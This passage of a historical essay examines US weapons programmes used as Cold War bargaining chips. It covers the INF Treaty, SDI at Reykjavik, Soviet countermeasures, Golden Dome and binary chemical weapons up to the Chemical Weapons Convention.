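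But another Soviet leader facing the same missiles might have held out. Soviet negotiators had traditionally insisted on equal reductions, whereas Gorbachev accepted very unequal ones. His reasons for dropping the link to space defences also had little to do with the missiles. In February 1987 his ally Alexander Yakovlev advised him that a quick, separate agreement was the best way to reach a larger treaty on long-range weapons before Reagan left office. The Soviet records therefore support both explanations, but they are incomplete because historians still have no access to the General Staff's archives.

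### What the protesters changed

Wittner credits the peace movement with the treaty, and his evidence is strongest on the American side. Reagan wrote that the zero option "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". After Reagan announced it, Richard Burt, a senior State Department official, told one of the movement's leaders with a chuckle that Washington had taken the idea from the protesters' banners.

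By making the offer to win over European voters, Reagan had made his terms hard to change, like the house buyer in Schelling's example. Shultz wrote that reversing the offer in 1987 would have been "political dynamite". This mattered because the missiles had gained supporters since their arrival. In February 1986 Thatcher told Nitze that removing them from Europe would call the 1979 decision into question, and the West German defence minister privately liked the idea of keeping some. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger opposed the treaty because it did nothing about Soviet superiority in conventional forces.

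The movement's effect on Moscow is less clear. When Gorbachev proposed dropping the link to space defences, he told the Politburo that doing so would be a response to world public opinion. Wittner takes this as evidence that antinuclear activists changed his policy. Savranskaya and Blanton think Yakovlev and other insiders mattered more. A leader may also mention public opinion to make a concession sound less like a defeat.

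Before 1983, the protests probably made Moscow less willing to compromise, because it hoped they would stop the missiles without Soviet concessions. The movement failed to prevent the deployment. If it had succeeded, the United States would have had much less to trade for the SS-20s.

### A mixed explanation

Bohlen and colleagues attribute the treaty to several causes, which they do not rank, including political change in Moscow, NATO's unity, advances in inspection and the long-range weapons that both sides kept as insurance. The dates allow a rough division of credit. NATO's resolve ended the Soviet hope of keeping the SS-20s while facing no American missiles. Protest helped push the United States to propose zero such missiles on both sides, and helped make that offer hard to withdraw. Gorbachev accepted the offer, which his predecessors had refused, and widened it.

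Under the walk-in-the-woods proposal of 1982, Moscow could have kept the Pershing II out of Europe altogether and still had 75 SS-20s in Europe and 90 in Asia, with a total of 495 warheads. Under the 1987 treaty, it gave up every SS-20 to have the Pershing II removed, although it also secured the removal of the American cruise missiles. By waiting, the United States got better terms than those it had passed up, but the improvement depended on a change of leadership in Moscow that nobody in Washington could have planned for in 1982.

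The case also qualifies the advice to fund a weapon and trade it before it exists. Four years of budgets, tests and promises did not persuade Moscow to scrap missiles it already had, and it did so only after the American missiles were in place. The Oka was an exception. Gorbachev gave up 239 of them partly in response to a threat to build American equivalents, but by then Moscow had seen NATO carry out a similar threat.

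### The cost of waiting, and the end of the treaty

The superpowers held no talks on these missiles for about fifteen months after the walkout. The Soviet Union also responded to the deployment by moving shorter-range missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The new American missiles left Soviet leaders little time to decide whether a warning was real. Andropov died in February 1984, and Chernenko was already ill when he took over.

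The best-known nuclear scares of the period were a false alarm at a Soviet early-warning centre in September 1983 and NATO's Able Archer exercise that November. Both came before the walkout, so the break in the talks did not cause them, although Soviet fear of the coming Pershing IIs may have made them more dangerous. The governments kept some contact after the walkout, and Reagan met Gromyko at the White House in September 1984.

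Nobody can quantify the risk of those months, and the absence of a war does not show that it was small. A fair account of what it took to get the treaty has to include that risk, along with the cost of missiles that the United States built and then destroyed. The walk-in-the-woods formula would have avoided much of the danger by keeping the Pershing II out of Europe, but it would have left some SS-20s in place.

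The treaty lasted 31 years. Between 2005 and 2007 Russian officials suggested they might leave it unless other countries also gave up the missiles it banned. In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of violating it, and according to Kieninger, Russia began deploying a prohibited cruise missile in 2017. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Gassert and colleagues add that both governments had come to see it as a handicap in dealing with China, which had never been bound by it.

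## A chip the owner would not sell: the Strategic Defense Initiative

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered Reagan a far larger bargain than American officials had sought for the MX or the Euromissiles. Both countries would scrap all their long-range nuclear weapons within ten years if the United States confined its work on space-based missile defences to the laboratory during that period. Reagan refused, but by 1991 the two governments had signed treaties on medium-range and long-range missiles, and neither treaty restricted the American programme.

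### A speech before a programme

Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in a televised speech on 23 March 1983. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004), about 80 per cent of the speech was about the need to rearm against the Soviet Union. Near the end he proposed a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete".

No such defence existed. Recent experiments with beam weapons had encouraged Reagan, according to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*, but the government did not formally set up the programme until January 1984. The physicist Frank von Hippel (2017) writes in *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* that by the time of Reykjavik the administration favoured a concept in which hundreds of powerful lasers in orbit would burn holes in Soviet missiles as they rose out of the atmosphere.

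Hitting a missile while its engines are still firing is attractive because the missile has not yet released its warheads and decoys, so one hit can destroy ten warheads. But the engines burn for only a few minutes, and a satellite in low orbit passes over the missile fields only briefly, so the defence needs a great many satellites to keep a few over the fields at any time.

The United States had spent more than $60 billion by the end of the century without producing a working system, according to the Center for History and New Media. That total must include the programmes that replaced SDI in 1993. Presidents Bush and Clinton were less enthusiastic than Reagan, but von Hippel notes that funding continued at about $5 billion a year.

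### Chip or lever?

Some officials saw the programme as something to trade. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's deputy national security adviser at the time of the speech, hoped to exchange it for deep cuts in Soviet missiles. Paul Nitze, who became an arms control adviser to Reagan and Shultz, was more cautious. In February 1985 he said that the United States should deploy defences only if they could survive an attack and cost less than the weapons needed to overwhelm them. A system that failed this test would be a good one to trade, because the United States would not want it anyway.

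Nitze also tried to find terms. In February 1987 he told Yuli Vorontsov, the chief Soviet negotiator, that Reagan had once suggested he explore "some package of mutual concessions" with a Soviet counterpart, for both governments to consider. The Soviet government had not taken up the idea, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1987).

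Reagan wanted the defence itself. He had assured Margaret Thatcher in December 1984 that he would negotiate with Moscow before deploying it, but he would not accept limits on the research. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger went further and called in early 1987 for deploying a first version that would include some weapons in space.

The Heritage Foundation's *Why SDI Is No Bargaining Chip* (1985) argued that no conceivable Soviet offer would justify giving up or delaying the programme. It reported that the State Department was pressing the White House for concessions, and that the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, had suggested a trade might break the deadlock in Geneva. Gorbachev had just told visiting American senators that he would accept "radical reductions" in nuclear weapons if Washington abandoned SDI. The paper countered that even a 50 per cent cut would leave the Soviet Union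 with 4,750 strategic warheads. It added that nobody could verify a ban on laboratory research, and that Congress would probably lose interest in funding such research once a treaty was in place.

SDI should instead be a "lever" to get results in Geneva. But a rival has little reason to make concessions to limit a weapon that its owner will never give up. The Heritage Foundation hoped for a different kind of agreement, in which both countries moved from offensive missiles towards defences. Moscow would have had to believe that the defences would work and that it could not defeat them cheaply.

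### The last session at Reykjavik

The State Department's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986) and the Soviet notes in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks* (1986) are the two surviving accounts of the final session. Their substance is the same, but their wording sometimes differs. For example, Gorbachev tells Reagan that he is three steps from becoming a great president in the American notes, but two steps in the Soviet notes.

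By late afternoon on 12 October the two sides had exchanged drafts that were close to each other.

| | Final American draft | Soviet draft |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 1991 | Cut strategic offensive arms by half | The same |
| By the end of 1996 | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles | Eliminate all strategic offensive arms, including bombers |
| ABM Treaty | No withdrawal for ten years | The same |
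| Research and testing | Whatever the treaty permits | Space-based parts only in laboratories |
| After ten years | Either side may deploy defences | Negotiate what to do next |

The two sides easily settled their difference over bombers. Reagan said it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons, Gorbachev agreed, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." Gorbachev then returned to his demand that SDI testing be confined to the laboratory.

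Gorbachev argued that if the Soviet Union was going to destroy its missiles over ten years, it had to be sure that the United States would not spend those years preparing a defence in space. He said he was not trying to end SDI. The Americans could do all the research they liked indoors, and he suggested that this could include mock-ups and prototypes. Reagan asked to leave the question of what the ABM Treaty allowed until a later meeting in Washington. Gorbachev answered that there was no package unless they settled that question.

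Reagan gave several reasons for refusing to confine SDI to the laboratory. He said that researchers eventually have to go outdoors to test what they have built. He also argued that a madman might one day build nuclear missiles again, and that a defence, which he offered to share with the Soviet Union, would be insurance against this. But he returned most often to his promise to the American people not to give up SDI. He said that conservatives were already attacking him and that accepting the word "laboratory" would badly hurt him at home, and he asked Gorbachev to drop the word as a favour.

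Gorbachev said he would have understood a request to buy more American grain, but not a request to allow tests in space, and that people at home would call him a fool if he agreed to it. Each leader thought his domestic audience would not forgive the concession, like the two governments in the bargaining example that both commit to a minimum of 6. The meeting ended without an agreement, although both men had said they wanted the cuts.

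Gorbachev's draft banned tests in space, which other countries can observe, so verification was not the obstacle. The draft allowed laboratory research, which avoided the Heritage Foundation's earlier objection that nobody could police a ban on it. The weapon Reagan was protecting was also years away. A Soviet government commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had judged that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000, and Reagan himself told Gorbachev that nobody could deploy space defences for ten years or so.

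Reagan had turned down the deal to protect SDI tests, but Congress soon limited their value by threatening not to pay for them. His administration had adopted a "broad interpretation" of the ABM Treaty that, as Nazarkin explains, would have allowed tests in space. In 1987 Senator Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, told Reagan that Congress would cut SDI funding deeply if he acted on that interpretation.

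### Sakharov's advice

Days after Reykjavik, a Soviet spokesman ruled out a separate agreement on the Euromissiles, saying "we cannot divide this package" (the Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Bars Separate Euromissile Pact*). Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought this was a mistake. Gorbachev had released him from nearly seven years of internal exile in December 1986, and in February 1987 Sakharov argued at a scientists' forum in Moscow that the Soviet Union should cut its missiles whatever the Americans did about SDI.

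In *Of Arms and Reforms*, Sakharov called the programme a "Maginot line in space", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. The Soviet Union could destroy the satellites with space mines or other anti-satellite weapons, or confuse the defence with decoys. It could also build missiles whose engines burned out sooner, which would leave the satellites less time to shoot and force the United States to put many more of them in orbit.

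His argument for dropping the package did not depend on trusting Washington. He thought the United States was unlikely to deploy SDI while both sides were reducing their missiles, because the programme would lose its popularity. If Washington deployed it anyway, the Soviet Union could stop its reductions and build mobile missiles and anti-satellite weapons, which would cost about as much as the arms race it faced by keeping the package. Dropping the package would therefore leave Moscow no worse off even if Washington deployed SDI, and much better off otherwise.

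The best objection was that a defence too weak to stop the existing Soviet force might stop a much smaller one. Sakharov replied that no one can put up hundreds of space stations overnight, and that Moscow could begin its countermeasures as soon as deployment began. This is reasonable if the Soviet economy could have supported the effort. Sakharov was sure that it could, and saw no chance that the Soviet Union would collapse politically or economically, but it did so within five years.

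Von Hippel, who helped organise the forum and presented Sakharov's proposal to Gorbachev at the Kremlin, gives Sakharov much of the credit for what followed. Gorbachev wrote later that year that he had discussed the forum with the Politburo before it decided to "untie the Reykjavik package". But others had made the same case. Yakovlev sent his memorandum the day before the Politburo met on 26 February, and American visitors had told Marshal Akhromeyev that further progress would be impossible unless the two sides negotiated each issue separately (the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019)).

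### Agreements without a price

Gorbachev also had a tactical reason for untying the package. According to the Politburo record at the National Security Archive, he believed that Reagan wanted to give SDI a political endorsement that would outlast his presidency. Gorbachev had begun to think that if Moscow answered with rebukes and more negotiations, the Americans would blame it for the deadlock and gain time to develop the system that linkage was meant to stop.

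In the paper that Vorontsov handed over on 28 February, the Soviet Union separated only the medium-range missiles and still made a treaty on long-range weapons conditional on keeping weapons out of space. Reagan (1987) welcomed the change three days later and congratulated the NATO allies on their firmness. The two governments signed the INF Treaty that December without any US concession on missile defence.

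Vorontsov told Nitze that day that Moscow could not tell whether Reagan was determined to violate the ABM Treaty or whether talk of early deployment was "merely meant to bring pressure upon them". He said the Soviets understood what Weinberger was trying to do but did not know whether he spoke for the president. Nitze told him that Reagan had decided against early deployment.

The Soviet link between long-range weapons and space defenses lasted until September 1989. At a meeting in Wyoming, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze said Moscow would sign and ratify START even without an agreement on space, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Gorbachev to Meet Next Year*. Secretary of State James Baker asked whether the link was gone, and Shevardnadze said it was (the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty*). He also promised to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar,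 which Washington considered a treaty violation.

The concession was smaller than it looked, because Shevardnadze added that each side could leave START if the other violated the ABM Treaty. Nguyen (1989) noted in *A Potential Soviet Compromise on Ballistic Missile Defense* that observers discounted the new position for this reason. Moscow had stopped asking for a promise in advance but kept the option of responding if the Americans deployed missile defenses, which was close to what Sakharov had recommended.

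### What Moscow planned to build

The best evidence on Soviet thinking comes from the papers of Vitaly Kataev, the defence industry official who described the SS-20 decision. Podvig uses them in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* to reconstruct two Soviet responses, one that imitated SDI and one that tried to defeat it.

The Soviet Union first responded to SDI by imitating it. On 15 July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved a large set of research programmes, intended to provide the technical base for a layered defence with weapons on the ground and in space by 1995. The defence industry had lobbied for them, and SDI made the lobbying easier. But most of the projects were older than SDI. The Skif, a laser weapon for attacking satellites, dated from 1976.

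The Skif became an embarrassment once Gorbachev began demanding a ban on tests in space. The test version that engineers had planned to launch in 1987 was to release targets and track them with a radar and a low-power laser, but officials cancelled these experiments that February. The Politburo approved the launch at the last moment, and on 15 May a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit. By September all work on its successor had stopped.

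The second response began on 14 October 1986, two days after Reykjavik, when the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures. The plans included engines that burned out sooner, missiles that rotated so a laser could not heat one spot, and warheads that could manoeuvre or glide. One design gave the heavy SS-18 eight separate second stages, so the defence would face eight targets while the engines were still firing. Planners also considered placing silos close together, as in the "dense pack" scheme that Congress had rejected for the MX.

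Most of these measures used proven technology and were relatively cheap. Gorbachev said the Soviet Union could frustrate SDI for a tenth of what the Americans spent on it. If he was right, the programme badly failed the condition that the rival must have no cheap response. The Soviet Union never deployed the missile countermeasures, because it planned to use them only if the arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty.

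Podvig thinks that having these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to go ahead with arms cuts. The dates only partly support this. The plans reached the Defence Council in July 1987, five months after Gorbachev had decided to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately, so they cannot explain that decision. Earlier advice from Velikhov's group might explain it. The plans could better explain why, in Podvig's view, the Soviet side effectively dropped the SDI issue at the Washington summit that December.

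The Soviet defence industry also made a bargaining-chip argument. In 1989 and 1990 the Foreign Ministry tried several times to cancel the IS-MU, a ground-launched anti-satellite weapon, to strengthen the Soviet position in the talks. The industry answered that the country would need the weapon to attack American defence satellites or to use as leverage. The industry won, and the IS-MU entered service in April 1991. Russia retired it in August 1993.

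### Did fear of SDI bring Moscow to terms?

The opposing view is that American technology frightened the Soviet Union into returning to the talks in 1985 and then forced it to make concessions. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, writes in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that he believes the programme played some part in ending the Cold War. The Heritage Foundation argued in 1985 that Moscow feared rapid American progress, which would devalue the Soviet Union's huge investment in missiles and might also improve NATO's conventional weapons.

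There is evidence for this. Moscow insisted in 1984 that any new talks cover weapons in space, and at Reykjavik Gorbachev made the whole package depend on limiting SDI. He probably would not have done so if he had already been certain that cheap countermeasures would work.

Former Soviet officials disagree, according to *Reagan, Bush, and Gorbachev*. Gorbachev has always denied that Western pressure drove his policies, but he had a motive to do so, because while in office he was answering conservatives who alleged that the West had imposed his reforms.

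Podvig's documents are more useful because their writers were not defending their reputations. They show that Soviet military and industrial planners did not specifically consider SDI until about 1985, after Moscow had agreed to return to the talks. Soviet positions on the main issues had not changed since 1983. Moscow had wanted limits on space weapons before Reagan's speech, and Washington gave way in 1984 and accepted them as a subject for negotiation. The documents also give no sign that SDI strained the Soviet economy, since most of the Soviet response consisted of old projects under new names or research that stayed on paper.

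Podvig goes too far when he finds no sign that Moscow ever considered trading its missiles for limits on SDI. Gorbachev offered such a trade to the senators in 1985 and to Reagan a year later. Podvig argues that Soviet leaders wanted the cuts anyway and saw SDI as an obstacle to them, not as something worth making concessions to limit. He may be right about their motives, but those motives would not have mattered to an American negotiator who was willing to accept the offer.

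SDI probably did have bargaining value for a short time. From the autumn of 1985 to the end of 1986, Soviet leaders were worried enough to ask for limits on it and not yet confident that they could defeat it. Reagan would not trade it, and its value faded as Soviet plans to counter it improved and Congress grew more hostile. The later Soviet concessions are poor evidence of the programme's leverage, because Gorbachev made them after he had stopped insisting on anything in return. Podvig (2013) calls SDI "counterproductive as a bargaining chip". It did delay agreement, because Moscow chose to link arms treaties to limits on SDI. This linkage held up a treaty on the Euromissiles for at least four months and one on long-range weapons for longer, though Moscow could have dropped it sooner.

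### Golden Dome

Missile defence and arms cuts became linked again after President George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty in 2002. His administration doubled the annual missile defence budget to about $10 billion, and by 2017 the country had 30 land-based interceptors in Alaska and California and defences on ships. In February 2004 Russia tested a gliding warhead and presented it as part of its answer to the American plans. The warhead came from a project that Soviet designers had proposed in 1987 as a way past SDI.

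President Trump's Golden Dome revives Reagan's idea of weapons in space that could destroy missiles soon after launch. Trump did not present the plan as a bargaining chip in 2025. His executive order that January called for a shield against attacks by any adversary, including the major powers. The order justified the shield as protection for the country and did not name a concession that would stop it. In May, Trump put the cost at about $175 billion and said he would finish the job that Reagan had started.

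Russia and China treated the American missile-defence plan as a reason to withhold cuts. In a joint statement on 8 May 2025 they called it deeply destabilising and complained that it denied any connection between offensive and defensive weapons. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits in New START, the last treaty on American and Russian long-range weapons, for a year after it expired in February 2026, provided the United States showed similar restraint. He said Russia would pay particular attention to preparations for putting interceptors in space.

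These reactions suggest that Russia and China would value a limit on Golden Dome. But Russia has had decades to work on countermeasures, and China can also add warheads and decoys. If Washington wanted to trade the plan away, it would probably get more for it before the two countries had paid for their responses.

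## Resuming production during treaty talks: binary chemical weapons

The Reagan administration never said what concession it would accept for giving up SDI, but it did name one for its planned binary chemical weapons. In March 1982 American delegates in Geneva said the United States would halt the programme if Moscow agreed to a treaty banning chemical weapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US offers Soviets a deal on chemical weapons ban* (1982). Production began in December 1987, after the Soviet Union had already made its most important concessions, and in 1990 the two governments agreed to stop making chemical weapons.

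### A safer shell, and who wanted it

Firing a binary shell breaks the barrier between its two chemicals, which then combine to form a nerve agent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1987) compares the design to epoxy glue. Backers argued that binary shells were safer to store and move than the existing "unitary" shells, which contain the finished agent, because the two chemicals stay apart until firing.

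American research on binary chemical weapons began in 1949. In 1969 President Nixon stopped the production of all chemical weapons but kept the existing stocks until the country could negotiate a treaty. The Army announced plans for a binary plant in 1973, and over the next eight years Congress, President Ford and President Carter each refused money for it. National Security Council staff wrote in a draft paper that the disagreement within the government came from differing views of what the country needed to deter a chemical attack. The Army originally wanted the binary shell as a weapon, not as a bargaining chip, and the claim that it would help the talks gave its supporters another argument.

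By the 1980s the main argument for the shell was that the Soviet Union had a large chemical arsenal and the United States could not respond in kind. General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee in 1985 that the country lacked a good capability to retaliate, "and the Soviets know it" (Los Angeles Times' *New Push On by Pentagon to Wion Nerve Gas Approval*). If the old stocks did deter Moscow, publicly calling them inadequate in order to get new ones weakened their deterrent effect.

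The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had advised several administrations on chemical weapons, thought the old stocks were good enough. He testified in May 1982 that the Army's own tests rated the nerve agent in all its heavy artillery shells as fully serviceable (Senate Committee on Appropriations, *Binary Chemical Weapons*, 1983). The new binary shell would cost at least $550, while bringing an old one up to standard would cost $20 to $30. Nobody had test-fired the new shell in its final form with the real chemicals.

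Senator Jake Garn of Utah, where the Army stored many of the old shells, wanted binary weapons because he thought they would be easier to transport and deliver. But he agreed with Meselson that politicians had wildly exaggerated the danger of leaks, and had offered to walk into a bunker where munitions were leaking. In April 1983 the General Accounting Office, which audits programmes for Congress, found in its report *Chemical Warfare* that the government knew little about how well its chemical weapons worked, and called for more evidence about Soviet capabilities.

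The programme's potential leverage depended on who was right in this dispute. The binary shell would have produced the same nerve agent as shells the United States already had, so Moscow had little new to fear if Meselson was right about the old stocks. If Vessey was right, the new shells would restore a threat that had lapsed, and Moscow might make concessions to prevent that.

### Congress and the allies

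Three days before Meselson testified, The New York Times published a discussion between him and Major General Fulwyler, who ran the Army's nuclear and chemical directorate. Fulwyler said the binary programme would probably give the United States its best leverage at the negotiating table, because the Soviets had so far had no incentive to make progress. Meselson replied that the United States itself had cut off the talks. The two governments had negotiated directly from 1977 to 1980, and the Reagan administration had let the talks lapse.

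The House refused to fund production in 1982 and again in June 1983. That July the Senate split evenly, and Vice President George Bush cast the deciding vote for $130 million to make nerve gas bombs and shells (The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate backs request for making nerve gas*). In November he broke a second tie, 46–46 (NZPA-Reuter's *Cash for nerve gas*). Neither vote led to production, because Congress as a whole still withheld the money. In May 1984 the House refused for a third year, by 247 votes to 179.

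Congress then required an outside review. Reagan appointed an eight-member commission, led by the retired diplomat Walter Stoessel, which heard more than 75 witnesses in two months. In June 1985 Reagan sent its report to Congress and summarized its findings that the existing stockpile was not an effective means of retaliation and that the binary programme, "far from impeding arms control, will provide an essential assist to our negotiating efforts". Because the commission had been asked about the country's chemical forces, its report is better evidence of how supporters argued for the programme than of what Moscow would do.

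The Senate had already voted 50–46 in May to keep $163 million for production. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves $163 Million for New Nerve Gas* (1985), opponents warned that starting production would damage the talks, while supporters stressed the poor state of the old stocks.

Later that year Congress approved the programme with conditions. *U.S. Chemical Weapons Are Needed to Deter Moscow's Poison Arsenal* (Hamm, 1986), a paper supporting the programme, reports that Congress blocked $21.7 million for the artillery shell until 1 October 1986 while the Pentagon met the conditions. One condition, that NATO accept the weapon, was hard to meet because many Europeans expected any chemical war to kill civilians in their own countries.

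NATO's defence ministers endorsed the American plans in May 1986, and the administration said this satisfied Congress, according to The Nation's *The Binary Nerve Gas Shell Game* (1986). But *New push for chemical weapons*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that year, reported that seven NATO members had declared they would never allow shipments of chemical weapons to American forces on their territory, and that six others had set conditions. In August the Senate narrowly voted to let production start in October, and a week later the House voted just as narrowly to delay it.

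Reagan also promised to withdraw the existing American chemical weapons from Europe by 1992. Julian Perry Robinson, a British specialist who testified alongside Meselson, had warned in 1982 that the binary programme might lead to the removal of those weapons. The United States now planned to build binary shells for a war in Europe but store them at home.

### What Moscow accepted before production began

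In April 1984 Bush, whose votes had twice kept the programme alive in the Senate, presented an American draft treaty in Geneva. It would have banned chemical weapons entirely and let international inspectors visit suspected sites, with no right of refusal. Many analysts thought Washington had included the inspection demand to prevent an agreement. The Federation of American Scientists says some officials had championed it because they were confident that Moscow would refuse. Moscow eventually accepted the demand, as it did the zero option for the Euromissiles.

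The dates below come from the Federation and from Meselson's testimony.

| Soviet concession | Date | State of the binary programme |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of suspected sites, in principle only | July 1979 | Carter was refusing the money |
| Inspectors to watch the destruction of stocks continuously | February 1984 | The House had refused the money twice |
| Inspection of the elimination of weapons plants | January 1986 | Congress had approved production, with conditions |
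| Inspection of the chemical industry | November 1986 | The House and Senate had disagreed over a delay |
| Immediate declaration of all stocks, checked by inspectors | February 1987 | Production was ten months away |
| Short-notice inspection with no right of refusal | August 1987 | Production was four months away |

In April 1987 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons. Until that year, the Soviet government had not admitted to having any. In October it showed foreign diplomats its munitions at Shikhany, a military site on the Volga, and in November Soviet scientists visited an American depot in Utah. The Soviets had turned down a similar invitation in 1983 because they did not want to reciprocate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Move Toward Pact to Ban Chemical Arms*.

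In 1986 the Association of the United States Army, a private group that supports the Army, argued that the American halt of 1969 had been "counterproductive" because Moscow had gone on making chemical weapons (AUSA's *The "Moral High Ground" of Chemical Weapons Has Been A Loser*). Meselson had told senators in 1982 that nobody knew whether it had. Gorbachev's announcement makes it likely that the Association was right about Soviet production, since a country that stops in the 1980s must have been producing until then. Neither the American halt nor the first few years of American plans to resume production had led the Soviet Union to stop.

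### Three explanations for the Soviet concessions

Production cannot explain concessions that came before it, but the prospect of production might, because four of the six concessions in the table came after Congress conditionally approved it in 1985. There is also evidence that Moscow disliked the programme. Soviet negotiators had wanted any treaty to require that binary weapons be destroyed first, but they relaxed this demand in 1987. That October, General Vladimir Pikalov, commander of the Soviet chemical troops, said that American production would create serious obstacles in the talks and might "torpedo" them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets See New U.S. Chemical Arms as Threat*.

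But the approval did not bring quick results. In June 1986 American officials complained that the talks had stalled because Moscow refused to accept inspections at short notice (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stall on Chemical Arms, U.S. Aides Say*). Moscow accepted them in August 1987. Five months earlier, it had proposed inspections at any time and place for the INF Treaty, where binary shells were not at issue. Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy on secrecy and inspection in general, not only in the chemical talks.

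The Federation of American Scientists reached much the same view in December 1987, when it called the American "stick" probably irrelevant to the Soviet position. The Federation was not neutral, since it opposed production and Meselson was its chairman. Still, the dates it gave are hard to reconcile with the Association's claim a year earlier that Moscow would negotiate seriously only once the United States had rebuilt its stockpile. If the programme helped at all, the vote to allow later production helped as much as the shells themselves could have.

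The talks continued after the United States started making the shells in December 1987, so those who feared that production would wreck them were also mistaken. They had some reason to worry, because the programme's supporters could argue that the country needed modern chemical weapons during the ten years that the draft treaty allowed for destroying old ones. Starting production just as the Soviet Union accepted a ban also gave the Soviets grounds to doubt that the United States wanted one.

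By 1987 there was more evidence for Robinson's related fear that other countries would copy the United States. France had announced plans to make binary weapons, and it wanted the treaty to let it keep and even enlarge its stockpile until near the end of the ten years. The American programme may have encouraged France, but France also had its own reason, since its stocks were far smaller than those of the superpowers.

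### Giving up the shells

On 1 June 1990 President Bush and Gorbachev agreed to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1990) confirms that the agreement ended American purchases of the binary shell, which was last ordered in fiscal year 1989. The case that the United States actually traded a bargaining chip is therefore stronger for the binary programme than for the MX.

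The United States gave up little in the trade. The contractor was so late with parts for the shells that it was still delivering the 1988 order in the autumn of 1990. The other planned binary weapon, a bomb called Bigeye, had more serious problems. Reagan had certified it as essential to national security in February 1988, but GAO found in August 1989 that its development problems remained unresolved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989).

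The United States also gave up little by agreeing to cut its stocks. Meselson had cited public estimates of 30,000 to 35,000 tons for the whole American stockpile, and Congress had already ordered the Army to destroy 90 per cent of the older weapons by 1994. That would have left about 3,500 tons at most, plus any binary weapons the country had built. The Soviet Union had announced the end of its production three years before it signed. The agreement added a Soviet commitment to destroy most of an arsenal that Western specialists thought was at least as large as the American one.

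In September 1991 GAO's *Arms Control* reported that carrying this out had been delayed because the two governments had not agreed on inspection procedures and the Soviets had not prepared their facilities. Inspection was also still holding up the worldwide treaty. Washington had been uneasy about its own proposal to let inspectors go anywhere since Moscow accepted it, because inspectors could also demand to see secret American sites unrelated to chemical weapons.

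In May 1991, before the treaty was finished, Bush announced that the United States would give up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons once it took effect. He had earlier cast votes for nerve gas. The Heritage Foundation objected that the country should keep a stockpile to deter states such as Russia, Iraq and North Korea.

Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* describes its inspections as the most extensive of any arms control treaty. The US Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997. Russia and the United States both missed their original deadlines for destroying their stocks, but Russia reported finishing in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

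### The work that inspectors did not find

Soviet scientists had meanwhile been developing a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichok. In 1992 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, publicly alleged that the work had continued while Moscow was negotiating a ban. If he was right, Gorbachev's government was accepting inspections while part of its military prepared weapons it did not plan to declare. His account does not show how much Gorbachev knew.

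The doubts continued after the Convention took effect. The Washington Times (2004) described a GAO report that said Russia had not fully declared its agents and weapons and was thought to be working on new agents that could circumvent the treaty. The report gave no details to support the second claim. In 2018 attackers used a Novichok agent against a former Russian spy in Britain, and the British and American governments blamed Russia.

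The treaty worked much better against large stockpiles than against small secret programmes. In the 1980s France put the smallest militarily useful stock at about 1,000 tons of agent, and the Federation of American Scientists thought a country that tried to hide that much would run a substantial risk of detection. An assassin needs only a tiny amount, and a laboratory that makes it is far harder to find. Soviet delegates raised a similar problem in 1982, objecting that the ingredients of American binary weapons could pass as pesticides and allow secret production.

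## When building was followed by agreement and when by an arms race

Washington traded away three of the seven weapons covered here: most of its missile defence, the Euromissiles and the binary chemical weapons. In the last column of the table, "believed" means that Moscow believed in the programme, "harmful" that the weapon would hurt Moscow, and "hard to match" that Moscow had no cheap response. "For sale" means that Washington preferred a deal to the weapon, and "checkable" that each side could verify compliance.

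| Weapon | Stated purpose | Did Moscow have or build its own? | Did Washington trade it? | Years from funding to treaty | Conditions that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Protect cities, later silos; leverage from 1970 | Already had one | Yes, most of it | 4 (1968–72) | For sale, checkable; partly believed and harmful |
| MIRV | Defeat Soviet defences, cover more targets | Built it about four years later | No | 28 (1965–93); treaty never took effect | Believed, harmful; hard to match and checkable only at first |
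| Sea-launched cruise missile | Leverage; answer Soviet naval missiles | Had some, later built long-range ones | No | 7 (1972–79); temporary limit, never ratified | Harmful; believed from about 1974 |
| MX | Threaten Soviet silos; leverage | Already had large MIRVed missiles | Only in START II | 10 (1983–93); treaty never took effect | Harmful, checkable; partly believed |
| Euromissiles | Reassure allies, answer the SS-20 | Already had the SS-20 | Yes | 8 (1979–87) | All five by 1987 |
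| SDI | Defend the country | Planned cheap countermeasures | No | No treaty limited it | Checkable; believed and harmful for a time |
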